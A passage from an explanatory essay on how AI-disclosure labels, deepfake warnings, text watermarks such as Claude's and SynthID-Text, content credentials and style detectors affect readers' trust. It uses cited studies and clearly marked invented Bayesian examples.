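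People understandably rely on a label when they can't tell from the picture whether it is real. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces. Their brain responses were much the same for real and generated faces but differed according to the label, and they looked at labelled faces in more and shorter glances. The study didn't measure belief, but it suggests that people in experiments notice the labels, so weak effects are probably not just due to people overlooking them.

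### Videos that people know are fake

For most labelled content, it is hard to say how much belief should fall. A deepfake of a confession is an easier case, because viewers who learn that the video is fake should return to roughly what they thought before watching it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether they do.

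In two experiments, Americans read about a fictional local official and watched what looked like secret footage of him admitting that he had taken a bribe. Some first saw a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. In the second experiment, 86% of the people who watched the deepfake without a warning said he was guilty and gave the video as a reason. With the warning, 47% still did, compared with 10% of the control group. The results were similar in a third experiment, about a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, where the figures were 88% without the warning and 56% with it.

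The second and third experiments also included an unedited recording of an actor giving the same confession, which counted as real within the story. Without a warning, people relied on the real and fake versions about equally, so a warning on the fake alone did help them tell the two apart. But when the researchers wrongly attached the warning to the real recording of the official, the share who judged him guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%.

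Disbelief in the warning doesn't fully explain why so many people still relied on the deepfake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who got the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty.

Some of them may have been more reasonable than they appear. The researchers counted anyone who answered "maybe yes" as believing that the video was fake. Suppose a viewer starts out 50% sure that the official is guilty. After the warning and the video, she is 70% sure that the footage is fake, and she would be certain of his guilt if it were real. She should now be 65% sure that he is guilty (the full 30% chance that the footage is real, plus half of the 70% chance that it is fake). She could consistently answer "maybe" to both questions. This defence doesn't apply to people who were sure that the video was fake.

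The story was also fictional, as Clark and Lewandowsky point out. Participants had to imagine an official and a video of him, and then imagine that the video was fake. Some may have answered as they would about a film character, whom viewers consider guilty even though they know an actor is playing him. Each condition in the last two experiments also had only 34 to 60 people.

A larger study found the same pattern. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Everyone read an account of a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake in which a woman says she saw a local politician driving the car. A warning said the video had been flagged as a deepfake and its content was therefore likely false. The warning made people think the politician less likely to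 be guilty, but they remained clearly more suspicious of him than people who had only read the account.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with convictions for fraud. Even the warning and the convictions together removed only about half of the video's effect. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*: information still affects people's judgement after they learn it is false. One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the story, which people fill with the original information if they have nothing else. Here, somebody had driven the car, and people had been given only one suspect. If so, a warning might work better with a true account of what happened, which a bare AI label never includes.

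How effective the warning seemed in this study also depended considerably on what was measured. In the first experiment, the warning accounted for about 27% of the variation in whether people thought the video was fake, after allowing for the other factor in the design, but only about 13% of the variation in how guilty they thought the politician was.

### Which reactions are mistakes

A label may be evidence of how reliable a text is, so a drop in belief is an error only if it doesn't match the real difference in accuracy, or if readers become worse at telling true claims from false ones.

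Labels often draw the objection that they reduce belief in true content as well as false, but this can be reasonable, because a reader who doesn't yet know which headlines are true can't apply the label only to the false ones. Suppose she is 70% confident in a headline that happens to be true and 30% confident in one that happens to be false, and that the label is 0.8 times as likely to appear on a true headline as on a false one. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should fall to 65% and 26%, a drop of nearly five points in each case. Altay and Gilardi found a similar drop for true and false headlines, which is roughly what a sensible reader would show if the label were weak evidence of error.

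If the ratings behave like probabilities, a fall of 2.7 points would lower a belief from 50% to just over 47%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. That drop would be the right size if, for example, AI systems wrote 27% of true headlines and 30% of false ones. Nobody seems to have measured the actual shares for headlines that carry labels.

Participants may have reacted too little, given what they thought the label meant. European broadcasters who audited AI assistants in 2025 found major accuracy problems in 20% of answers about news. If a reader would normally expect errors in about 5% of headlines but believes that no journalist has looked at this one, they have reason to lose far more than three points of confidence. If a journalist did check the headline, even a small drop may be unjustified. In that case the reader has guessed wrong about what the label means, a mistake that a one-sentence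 definition corrected in the second experiment.

The researchers who studied images ran into a fact that bears on this. They took their posts from fact-checking sites, and couldn't find enough true claims with AI-generated pictures, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false posts. In their experiment, the label told people nothing about whether a claim was true. On the sites where they looked, it would have been quite strong evidence that a claim was false. A participant who had learned to distrust such pictures online would do badly in the experiment by following a rule that works elsewhere. (Fact-checkers mostly collect suspicious posts, so the rule may work less well on an ordinary news site.)

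Falling discernment is harder to justify, because no single likelihood ratio would support lowering belief in true posts while raising it in false ones. If Lin and Zhang's result holds up, their participants were making a mistake. A small decline in discernment is weaker evidence of a mistake. The same evidence moves a belief of 50% by more percentage points than a belief of 5%, so the gap between belief in true and false items can shrink even for a perfect reasoner. The image study is the better test of the two because its sensitivity measure largely avoids this problem, although the decline it found was slight.

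| | Can it tell whether the drop was the right size? | Can it tell whether discernment fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | No, because the accuracy of real labelled headlines is unknown | Yes. It stayed about the same |
| Wang and colleagues | No, for the same reason | No, because there was no false article |
| Gallegos and colleagues | No, and readers could judge some of the arguments themselves | No, because the researchers had removed the errors |
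| Lin and Zhang | No | Yes. It disappeared, but with only eight posts |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | No, because the researchers chose how many claims were true | Yes. It fell slightly |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | Largely. It was too small, unless viewers doubted the warning | Yes, for real and fake videos. It rose when only the fake carried the warning |
| Spearing and colleagues | Largely. It was too small, unless viewers doubted the warning | No, because every video was a deepfake |

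The deepfake studies come closest to showing whether belief falls by the right amount, because the viewers who saw or heard no accusation provide a standard for comparison. To judge this for ordinary text, researchers would need to know how accurate labelled content is. They could collect 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled posts as they appear on one website, check every claim, and then show the posts to readers with and without the labels. If 20% of the labelled posts and 12% of the unlabelled ones were false, readers should be about eight percentage points less confident in the labelled posts on average.

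## How labels affect publishers and unlabelled content

A label on one post can also change how much readers trust its publisher, which a publisher has to consider when deciding whether to disclose AI use. The label can also change how readily readers believe unlabelled posts, including those from publishers who have never used AI.

### The cost of admitting AI use

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people and found in every one that trust fell when someone admitted to using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports, for example, that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

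Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people said that AI had only proofread their work, or that a human had reviewed the output. Trust also fell among participants who knew AI well and used it often. LeeYouk (2026) reports in *Unspectacular Feed* that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

Schilke and Reimann think disclosing AI use reduces trust because it reduces legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in a proper and accepted way. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into three judgements: whether the person works in the usual way, whether they are committed to the job, and whether the result reflects their own views. Disclosing AI use lowered all three, and trust fell with them. In one of their examples, a manager says she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues may feel that she has avoided the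 judgement her job calls for, even if the shortlist is good.

Some of this is reasonable. A student wants the professor to have read the essay, and learns from the disclosure that the professor may not have. But these are mostly judgements about a person, and they don't show that anyone thought the work contained more errors. The first judgement should also matter less as AI use becomes ordinary, and Schilke and Reimann say the penalty may fade.

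### News organisations

In news, too, a label can lower trust in the source without much changing how people rate the work. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon had 1,483 Americans read one of three AI-generated articles from an invented news organisation. The articles covered the film *Barbie*, a summit of world leaders and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. Participants who saw a notice that the organisation had used AI rated its trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.9 among those who saw no notice. The two groups rated the articles as about equally accurate and fair.

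These ratings can be consistent, because a reader may find nothing wrong with an article about *Barbie* and still expect an organisation that automates its writing to make mistakes in future articles. The organisation was fictional, so participants could not weigh the notice against its past reporting. Toff and Simon first released the study in December 2023, when few people had much experience of AI-written news.

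Some versions of the article ended with links to the reports that the AI system had drawn on. These links largely offset the loss of trust caused by the AI notice, but they did not significantly raise trust overall.

Explaining how journalists had used AI was less successful. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes a project in which ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland added notices to real stories. A journalist had reviewed all the AI-assisted content, and most notices mentioned this. Among readers who answered a survey linked from the notice, 42% said the notice made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said it made them more likely to. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to answer, so these figures may not represent the whole audience.

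Trusting News also ran two experiments on more representative samples and found a milder reaction. Notices about using AI to transcribe interviews or analyse documents slightly lowered trust in the organisation. The drops for notices about first drafts and summaries were not statistically significant, and a notice about translation made almost no difference. In the first experiment, confidence in the organisation rose as the notice gave more detail about how and why journalists had used AI and who had checked the result. But confidence was highest among people who saw no notice, or one saying that nobody had used AI.

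Extra detail may even do harm. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested notices of different lengths on news stories. According to LeeYouk's summary, detailed notices made people check sources more but reduced trust and subscriptions, even though participants said they preferred detail. A list of sources works better, possibly because readers can use it to check the article, whereas they have to take the publisher's word that an editor reviewed everything.

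The two news studies differ on who reacts most. In Toff and Simon's experiment, the notice reduced trust in the organisation most among people who trusted the news and knew how journalists work, and had no effect on trust among those who distrusted the news entirely. In the newsroom survey, people who distrusted the news were more likely to say that the notice had lowered their trust. The experiment is the better guide, because it compared people who saw the notice with people who didn't. Someone who never trusted the story can truthfully report disliking the notice even though they had no trust to lose. If the experiment is right, outlets with the most trusting audiences lose the most trust by disclosing.

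### Real photographs that readers take for AI

A publisher can suffer similar harm without using AI. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Half saw the original news agency photograph, with or without its credit. The other half saw a closely matched AI-generated image, with or without a label. Participants could then ask for the site's weekly newsletter, and afterwards they said whether they thought the image was AI-generated.

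| What participants saw | Asked for the newsletter | Thought the image was AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, with credit | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI image, labelled | 37.2% | 51.6% |

Neither the AI image nor the label significantly changed demand for the newsletter. Demand differed much more with what people believed about the image. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, and they also thought less of the site, even when the image was a real photograph.

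Adena and colleagues conclude that believing the image was AI-generated changed people's behaviour, but they could not assign beliefs at random. People who disliked the article may have been readier to call its picture fake, especially as they were asked about the image after deciding about the newsletter. The researchers partly address this by looking at people whom the randomly assigned label had led to believe that the image was AI-generated. These people rated the site lower, but the estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to show whether the belief affected it.

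The flat averages in the table are consistent with the study's conclusion. The share of people who thought the image was AI-generated was only about nine points higher with the labelled AI image than with the credited photograph. If that belief lowers demand by ten points, the average should fall by just under one point, which is too small for the study to detect because it could detect only changes of more than about five points.

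They also report that AI images *raised* demand by about ten points among people who misjudged the image's origin. In this group, those who saw the AI image thought it was real, and those who saw the photograph thought it was AI-generated. The comparison therefore mostly reflects the same gap in belief, and doesn't show that undetected AI images attract subscribers.

### Why honest publishers might stop disclosing

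A publisher who discloses using AI loses trust that a silent competitor keeps, unless somebody exposes the competitor. In University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report that trust fell most steeply when other people uncovered AI use that someone had kept quiet, but they don't say there how much steeper the fall was.

An outlet's incentive to disclose AI use depends on how likely exposure is and how much trust it would lose if exposed. Suppose that disclosure lowers trust by 0.4 points, as in Toff and Simon's experiment, and that exposure would lower it by three times as much, or 1.2 points. An outlet that doesn't disclose then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. If the chance is one in ten, it loses an average of 0.12 points, compared with 0.4 if it discloses.

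Some people seem not to disclose their AI use. Dibia cites a study that ran AI detection on 14,419 self-published novels. Some of the books with substantial detected AI text sold well, and none of those books disclosed AI use. Detectors make mistakes, so a few of them may have had nothing to disclose. One of the two content creators LeeYouk interviewed at the start of her project had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout. The creator considered this too minor to mention, and worried that a label would make people assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past.

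A publisher can also disclose AI use where few people will look. In one of the Trusting News experiments, more than 80% of participants noticed a disclosure at the bottom or side of the page, but only 44% on average noticed one that appeared when they moved the cursor over an icon. For translated stories, only 26% did. Trusting News suggests that a notice readers have to click on could be a "happy medium". It would do less harm to the publisher's reputation, but mainly because many readers wouldn't learn about the AI use.

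If the careful publishers are the ones who disclose, a label can end up pointing readers in the wrong direction. Here is an invented set of 1,000 articles:

| | Articles | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people, no label | 400 | 32 | 8% |
| AI-generated, checked and labelled | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| AI-generated, unchecked and unlabelled | 400 | 80 | 20% |

Overall, 15% of the AI-generated articles are wrong, nearly twice the share for those written by people. Only 5% of the labelled articles are wrong, though, compared with 14% of the unlabelled ones, half of which are AI-generated too. In this example, a reader should therefore trust the labelled articles *more*, although the overall figures might sensibly lead her to distrust anything with an AI label. The label is better evidence of the publisher's honesty and care than of whether AI was involved.

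This reversal happens only if honest publishers also tend to be careful. A website that publishes thousands of unchecked articles may have no reputation to protect, and might label them all. A label would then be a sign of carelessness. Readers need to know who tends to disclose, which depends on penalties as well as conscience.

Trust in people who disclosed using AI fell even when disclosure was compulsory, but compulsory disclosure can remove the advantage of staying silent if people who hide their AI use are likely to get caught. Schilke and Reimann suggest that strict enforcement with AI detectors could motivate people to comply. But an unreliable detector would also accuse people who have never used AI, and they would lose trust as if they had been caught using it.

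### What readers infer from a missing label

Social media companies had a related problem with fact-checking. After the 2016 American presidential election, Facebook began attaching warnings to false stories. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested similar warnings on 5,271 Americans, who each rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, 12 true and 12 false. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw six of the false headlines marked as disputed by fact-checkers.

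People believed the marked headlines a little less. They also believed the unmarked ones, including the six that were false, somewhat more than the first group did. Pennycook and colleagues call this the *implied truth effect*. Readers seem to take the lack of a warning as a sign that somebody checked the story and found nothing wrong.

Bayes' rule partly supports this inference. Suppose a reader thinks that a headline is as likely to be true as false, and that fact-checkers mark half of all false headlines with a warning and no true ones. A true headline is then twice as likely as a false one to be unmarked, so her confidence in an unmarked headline should rise from 50% to 67%. In the experiment, 67% would have been exactly right, because 12 of the 18 unmarked headlines were true. But she can't tell which six are false, so she also becomes more confident in those.

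Outside the experiment, fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what people post. If they mark one false headline in ten, a reader who starts out 50% confident in a headline should become only about 53% confident when she sees no warning. A reader who overestimates how much fact-checkers examine will therefore trust unmarked stories too much.

The implied truth effect appeared again in a second experiment, in which 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. It disappeared, and even reversed slightly, when the researchers also marked some of the true headlines as true, which made it clear that nobody had checked the unmarked ones. Explaining the labelling policy without adding such marks may not be enough, as Mitrevska and colleagues note that the effect persists even when researchers tell participants how the labelling works.

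Unlike a fact-check, an AI label describes how someone made the content, but readers can draw the same kind of conclusion from its absence. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also found in their experiment with pictures that people believed false claims with human-made pictures more often when other pictures had AI labels. Their statistical model implies a rise of about three percentage points, about as much as the labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated pictures.

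In this experiment, the extra belief was a mistake, because half of the claims with human-made pictures were false. Someone with no technical skill could exploit this mistake by posting a real photograph of one flood with a caption about another, since the photograph would correctly have no AI label.

Some participants saw a version in which a few AI-generated pictures had no label and a few human-made ones were wrongly labelled as AI-generated. They were worse at rejecting false claims with AI-generated pictures than participants who saw only correct labels, presumably because the missing labels made some of those pictures look trustworthy.

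### Suspicion in a mixed set

A missing label can also leave readers suspicious. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2019), Jakesch, French and colleagues asked participants to rate how trustworthy Airbnb hosts seemed from their profiles. According to the summary in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), participants who thought AI had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as those who thought people had written them all. Only participants who believed they were seeing a mixture placed less trust in the hosts whose profiles they thought were AI-written, whether because of a label or a suspicion. The researchers named this the "Replicant Effect", after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*.

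Mitrevska and colleagues report that the profiles were identical and all written by people, so the profiles themselves can't explain the result. One possible explanation is the likelihood ratio, which here is the share of reliable hosts who use AI divided by the share of unreliable hosts who do. If every host uses AI, the ratio is 1, and a guest learns nothing about a host's reliability from knowing that the host uses it. In a mixed market, if 30% of reliable hosts and 60% of unreliable ones choose to use AI, the ratio is one half, and a guest has some reason to prefer hosts who don't. Another possibility is that people had nothing to compare the profiles with until they saw both kinds. Either explanation suggests that the penalty for AI use could shrink once nearly everyone uses it.

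Until then, most websites are mixed sets, and readers may suspect any unlabelled item. How often they do so is hard to measure. In Adena and colleagues' study, more than 40% of people took a real photograph for an AI image, but they had to answer yes or no, so many of those answers may have been guesses. Suspicion seems rarer when nobody asks about it. Dibia found that only 4.4% of critical reviews of bestselling books on Amazon accused the book of being AI-generated. The share was 35% for books about generative AI, but below 6% in every other category, including gardening. Reviewers may also have had suspicions that they didn't mention.

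### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

People embarrassed by a genuine recording can exploit this suspicion by claiming the recording is fake, as a politician might do with a tape of a bribe. The benefit that guilty people get from being able to dismiss real evidence this way is called the *liar's dividend*.

Such a denial should carry little weight on its own, because guilty and innocent politicians both have a reason to make it. It may still work by reminding people that fakes exist, or by giving supporters an excuse to ignore the evidence. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested this in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses in which the politician called the story false. These denials won back some support, more than an apology or silence did. But they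 worked mainly when participants had only read about the scandal, and were largely ineffective when participants saw a video of it.

This suggests that recordings still had much of their special authority at the time. But the experiments took place before most people could make a realistic video by typing a request, so denials may work better now. Other evidence suggests that it is easy to make people doubt genuine video. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two studies in which warnings about deepfakes made viewers more sceptical of real and fake videos alike, and Clark and Lewandowsky found that a mistaken warning made people less likely to rely on a real confession. Those warnings didn't come from the person accused, though, and a politician's own denial is presumably less convincing.

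Labels could weaken such denials if they caught nearly every fake, because an unlabelled video would then very probably be genuine. But LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which the platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in high-risk areas.

Incomplete labelling helps both the people whom genuine videos incriminate and the people who post fakes. Suppose, as in the earlier bribery example, that there are 45 genuine videos and 45 fakes. If platforms label a third of the fakes, 30 unlabelled fakes remain alongside the 45 genuine videos, so an unlabelled video has a 60% chance of being genuine. A guilty politician can still plausibly claim that a genuine video is a fake the platform missed. A viewer who assumes that platforms catch nearly all fakes will believe the 30 unlabelled ones too easily.

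## What a watermark or its absence tells a reader

A *watermark* is a pattern that an AI system builds into content while generating it, so unlike a label, it doesn't depend on somebody admitting to AI use or noticing it. A detector can find the pattern, but readers can't see it. In text, the pattern lies in the choice of words.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "grey" and "overcast" are both likely to come next and readers hardly care which one does. The software normally uses an arbitrary random number to choose between them, but with a watermark it uses a secret key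 and the few preceding words instead.

The choices still look random because the same key may favour "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in another. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The players would notice no difference, but someone who knew the digits and had a list of the moves could work out where the moves came from.

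Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google developed and uses in Gemini. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it works:

1. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a number, called a seed.
2. The seed gives each candidate for the next token a row of scores, each 0 or 1. The software draws several candidates according to the model's own probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. The first score decides the first round, the second score the second round, and so on. The winner becomes the next token.
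3. To test a text later, a detector uses the key to work out the same scores again and averages them. Tournament winners tend to have high scores, so a marked text averages more than one half, while an unmarked text averages about one half. If the average is above a set threshold, the detector reports a mark.

Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* describes a small tournament with eight entries, four of which are "grey", the most likely word. Over the three rounds, "grey" scores 1, 0 and 1, and "overcast" scores 0, 1 and 0. "Overcast" therefore eliminates one "grey" in the second round but loses to another in the final. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. The detector needs the key and the text but not the prompt or the model, so testing takes little compute.

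The watermark doesn't seem to make text worse. Dathathri and colleagues compared users' ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without, and found no significant difference in the rates of thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a smaller test with another Google model, people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions, and their ratings of correctness didn't differ significantly. A reader therefore has no reason to think a text is less accurate just because it has a watermark.

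### Where the signal is strong and where it is weak

One word that matches a watermark's pattern, such as "grey", proves nothing, because a person might also have written it. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* compares the word choices to coin flips, where one head means nothing but hundreds in a row mean the coin is probably loaded.

A watermark may change word choices only slightly. Suppose that word choices match the key 50% of the time by chance in unmarked text and 60% of the time in marked text.

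| Free word choices in the text | Choices that fit in a typical marked text | Chance that an unmarked text fits at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 21% |
| 100 | 60 | 3% |
| 400 | 240 | 0.004% |

*TextSeal* (2026), a paper that proposes a different watermark, gives a formula for measuring this kind of evidence in SynthID-Text:

z = (S − Nμ₀) / (σ₀√N)

S is the text's total score, N is the number of tokens, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the average and standard deviation of one token's score in unmarked text. In the simplified example, where each choice scores 1 if it fits and 0 if it doesn't, μ₀ and σ₀ are both 0.5, so z is 1, 2 and 4 in the three rows. The excess of fitting choices grows in proportion to the text's length, but the variation due to luck grows only with the square root of the length, so a text four times as long gives a z twice as high.

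A word helps reveal a watermark only if the model could have chosen a different one. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so nearly every entry in the tournament is the same word and the key has almost no effect on the result. Code usually carries a weaker watermark than prose because a different term could break the program, although comments leave more freedom. A formal proof probably carries a weak watermark for the same reason. Dathathri and colleagues add that more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next tokens, so watermarks may become harder to detect as models improve.

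The signal is also weak when an AI system has only corrected someone's grammar, because nearly all the words are the person's own and only the few corrections can carry the mark.

A watermark would be very hard to detect in the paracetamol paragraph, because it has only 30 words and many of them can't be changed without changing the facts. It would be much easier to detect in a chatbot's long story about a holiday. Unfortunately, short factual claims are often the text readers most need help with.

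The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with EU law, calls for watermarks in plain text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the threshold came out of discussions with major providers. According to the Code, a watermark in a text above the threshold may still be less reliable than one in a very long text.

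### Who can test for Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced the watermark in August 2026 in response to EU law, and applies it worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that support it. By December, the list included older models such as Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these older models may not mark their text reliably if a developer has changed the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

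Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most readers can't test for the mark. In December 2026 the detector was still in a private preview for regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some companies that need to check their own output. Anthropic says it plans to widen access. The Code of Practice lets companies restrict access to text detectors this way for now, because the detectors can give misleading results.

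The person who finds the paracetamol paragraph on a forum therefore can't even get a negative result. She knows only that nobody has told her about a positive result, which is hardly evidence.

A fact-checker with access to Claude's detector can test only for Claude's mark. Gemini's text carries a mark with a different key, so the detector won't detect it. OpenAI focused its marking efforts on images and audio rather than text, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). People can also run freely downloadable models on their own computers, where watermarking is difficult to enforce. Much AI-generated text may therefore carry no mark that a given detector could find.

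### Content credentials

Claude also attaches a *content credential* to images and some other files. This is a small, cryptographically signed record, kept in the file's metadata (information stored alongside the content), that Claude made or processed the file. It follows C2PA, an open standard that camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs also use.

A credential doesn't have the statistical uncertainty of a watermark. A valid signature is as good on a tiny image as on a large one, because it shows who signed the credential and that nobody has altered it since. Anyone can check a file's credentials on a free web page, Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, though the page doesn't test text.

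Credentials can also hold details that a bare "AI-generated" label omits. The Code encourages but does not require companies to record the name of the system, the company and the time, and it permits them to add the model's version. For edited content, it also encourages them to record the kind of change the system made, such as removing an object. A viewer could then tell whether an AI system had brightened a photograph or erased a person from it.

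The main weakness of a credential is that it can disappear when someone converts the file to another format, saves it again or takes a screenshot. A PDF or a Word document can carry one, but plain text pasted into a forum can't. Readers can infer very little about where a picture came from if it has no credential, because it may be an AI-generated image that somebody photographed on a screen or a genuine photograph from a camera that never added one.

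Companies often use both kinds of mark because neither is foolproof. Puccetti (2026) concludes in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* that marks can be lost or imitated and that no single method meets all the requirements of EU law.

### What a hit and a miss are worth

Anthropic's help page doesn't give error rates for the detector, so the numbers here are invented. In this example, AI systems generated 4,000 of 10,000 texts and people wrote the rest. Half of the AI-generated texts have a watermark, and the detector finds 80% of those, or 1,600. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the human texts, or six.

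AI generated 99.6% of the 1,606 texts with a hit and 29% (2,400) of the 8,394 without one. A reader who started with a 40% estimate that a text was AI-generated should be almost certain after a hit, and should still think it fairly likely after a miss. The likelihood ratio for AI generation is 400 for a hit and about 0.6 for a miss. Anyone who treats a miss as proof of human writing overtrusts it, much as readers overtrust unlabelled headlines.

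The two inferences fail for different reasons:

| Assumptions | Share AI-generated after a hit | Share AI-generated after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 99.6% | 29% |
| Only 10% of AI-generated texts carry marks | 98% | 38% |
| All AI-generated texts carry marks | 99.8% | 12% |
| Detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts | 96% | 29% |
| Detector wrongly flags 5% of human texts | 84% | 30% |
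| Only 10% carry marks, and detector wrongly flags 5% | 52% | 39% |

How much a reader learns when the detector finds no mark depends mostly on how many AI-generated texts carry one. If only a tenth of them do, the probability that the text is AI-generated falls only from 40% to 38%, so the reader learns little. Even if every AI-generated text carried a mark, 12% of the texts with no detected mark would be AI-generated, because the detector overlooks a fifth of the marks. The value of a hit depends more on the rate of false alarms. A hit is nearly useless only when false alarms are common and marks are rare.

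A false-alarm rate of 1% is plausible, since Dathathri and colleagues used that rate when they compared watermarks. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more marks. Dathathri's team also tested a detector that could decline to give a verdict when the evidence was unclear, which keeps both kinds of error low but leaves some texts unjudged. Error rates may also change with the type of text. *TextSeal* reports that one version of the SynthID-Text detector, which learns from examples, became much less accurate on kinds of text that weren't among those examples.

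A hit is also weaker evidence where AI-generated text is rare. Suppose 2% of the essays a teacher receives are AI-generated, half of those carry marks, and the detector again finds 80% of the marks. Then 89% of the flagged essays are AI-generated if the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, but 45% are if it is 1%. At the higher rate, a teacher who accused every flagged student would be wrong in most cases.

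### What a detected mark leaves open

All these figures assume that an AI system generated every text that really carries a mark. But a mark shows only that an AI system was probably involved. Suppose 600 of the 6,000 human texts had gone through an AI system for editing, and this left a detectable mark in 120 of them. About 1,725 texts would then get a hit. AI would have been involved in 99.7% of those but would have generated only 93%. Nearly all the rest would be people's own writing with some AI edits.

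If Claude translates the pharmacist's Polish advice into English, it chooses every English word, so the translation can carry as strong a watermark as a text Claude made up. The watermark doesn't show that the ideas came from Claude. CEPA, a think tank, raises this problem for people who work in English as a second language. It cites a British Council estimate that they outnumber native speakers by about four to one. Many of them have good reason to use AI for their wording, and a watermark could lead readers to suppose that AI did their thinking too.

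A watermark also doesn't show whether anyone has checked the text. If a pharmacist compares every figure in a chatbot-written leaflet with the official guidance and finds nothing to change, the mark stays the same. If she adds a missing caution about low body weight, most of the mark remains, and a detector that finds it won't show that she improved the advice.

A watermark does not show that a claim is false. Watermarking uses a key to choose between words that would serve equally well, and it leaves the same kind of pattern in wrong sentences as in right ones. Detecting a watermark should therefore affect a reader's belief in a claim only through what it shows about the claim's origin.

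A hit can have little effect on a reader's trust even when it is nearly conclusive evidence that AI was involved. In the earlier example of dosing advice, learning that an AI system wrote a paragraph lowered a reader's confidence in it from 90% to 82%. If those paragraphs were long enough to carry watermarks, and half of the AI-written ones did, a hit from the same detector would also lower her confidence to 82%, while a miss would raise it only to 91%.

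### Detectors that judge style

Companies such as Pangram and GPTZero sell detectors that look for typical AI phrasing. Anthropic gives the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly" as examples. These detectors don't need a secret key, so the public can use them, and they can detect text from systems that add no watermark.

AI-text detectors do very well when a text is wholly human or wholly AI-generated. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero each classified 200 human and 200 AI-generated texts without a mistake, although 200 correct verdicts on human texts can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 1%. A larger test in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) gives a firmer figure, with Pangram wrongly flagging one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts, or 0.02%.

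But Pangram also missed many abstracts that AI systems had rewritten, ranging from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. The share depended strongly on which version of a model had rewritten them. With these error rates, a text that Pangram classified as human in the example of 10,000 texts would have a 15% to 23% chance of being AI-generated. This is better than the watermark's 29%, because a style detector doesn't rely on AI companies to mark their text. That advantage may not hold for other kinds of writing.

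Companies' own figures can overstate how accurate their AI detectors are. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists several such figures, including Pangram's claim of 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text. In an independent comparison, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), Pangram scored 98%, GPTZero 91% and Originality.ai 90%. Originality.ai caught more AI-generated text but also flagged more human writing.

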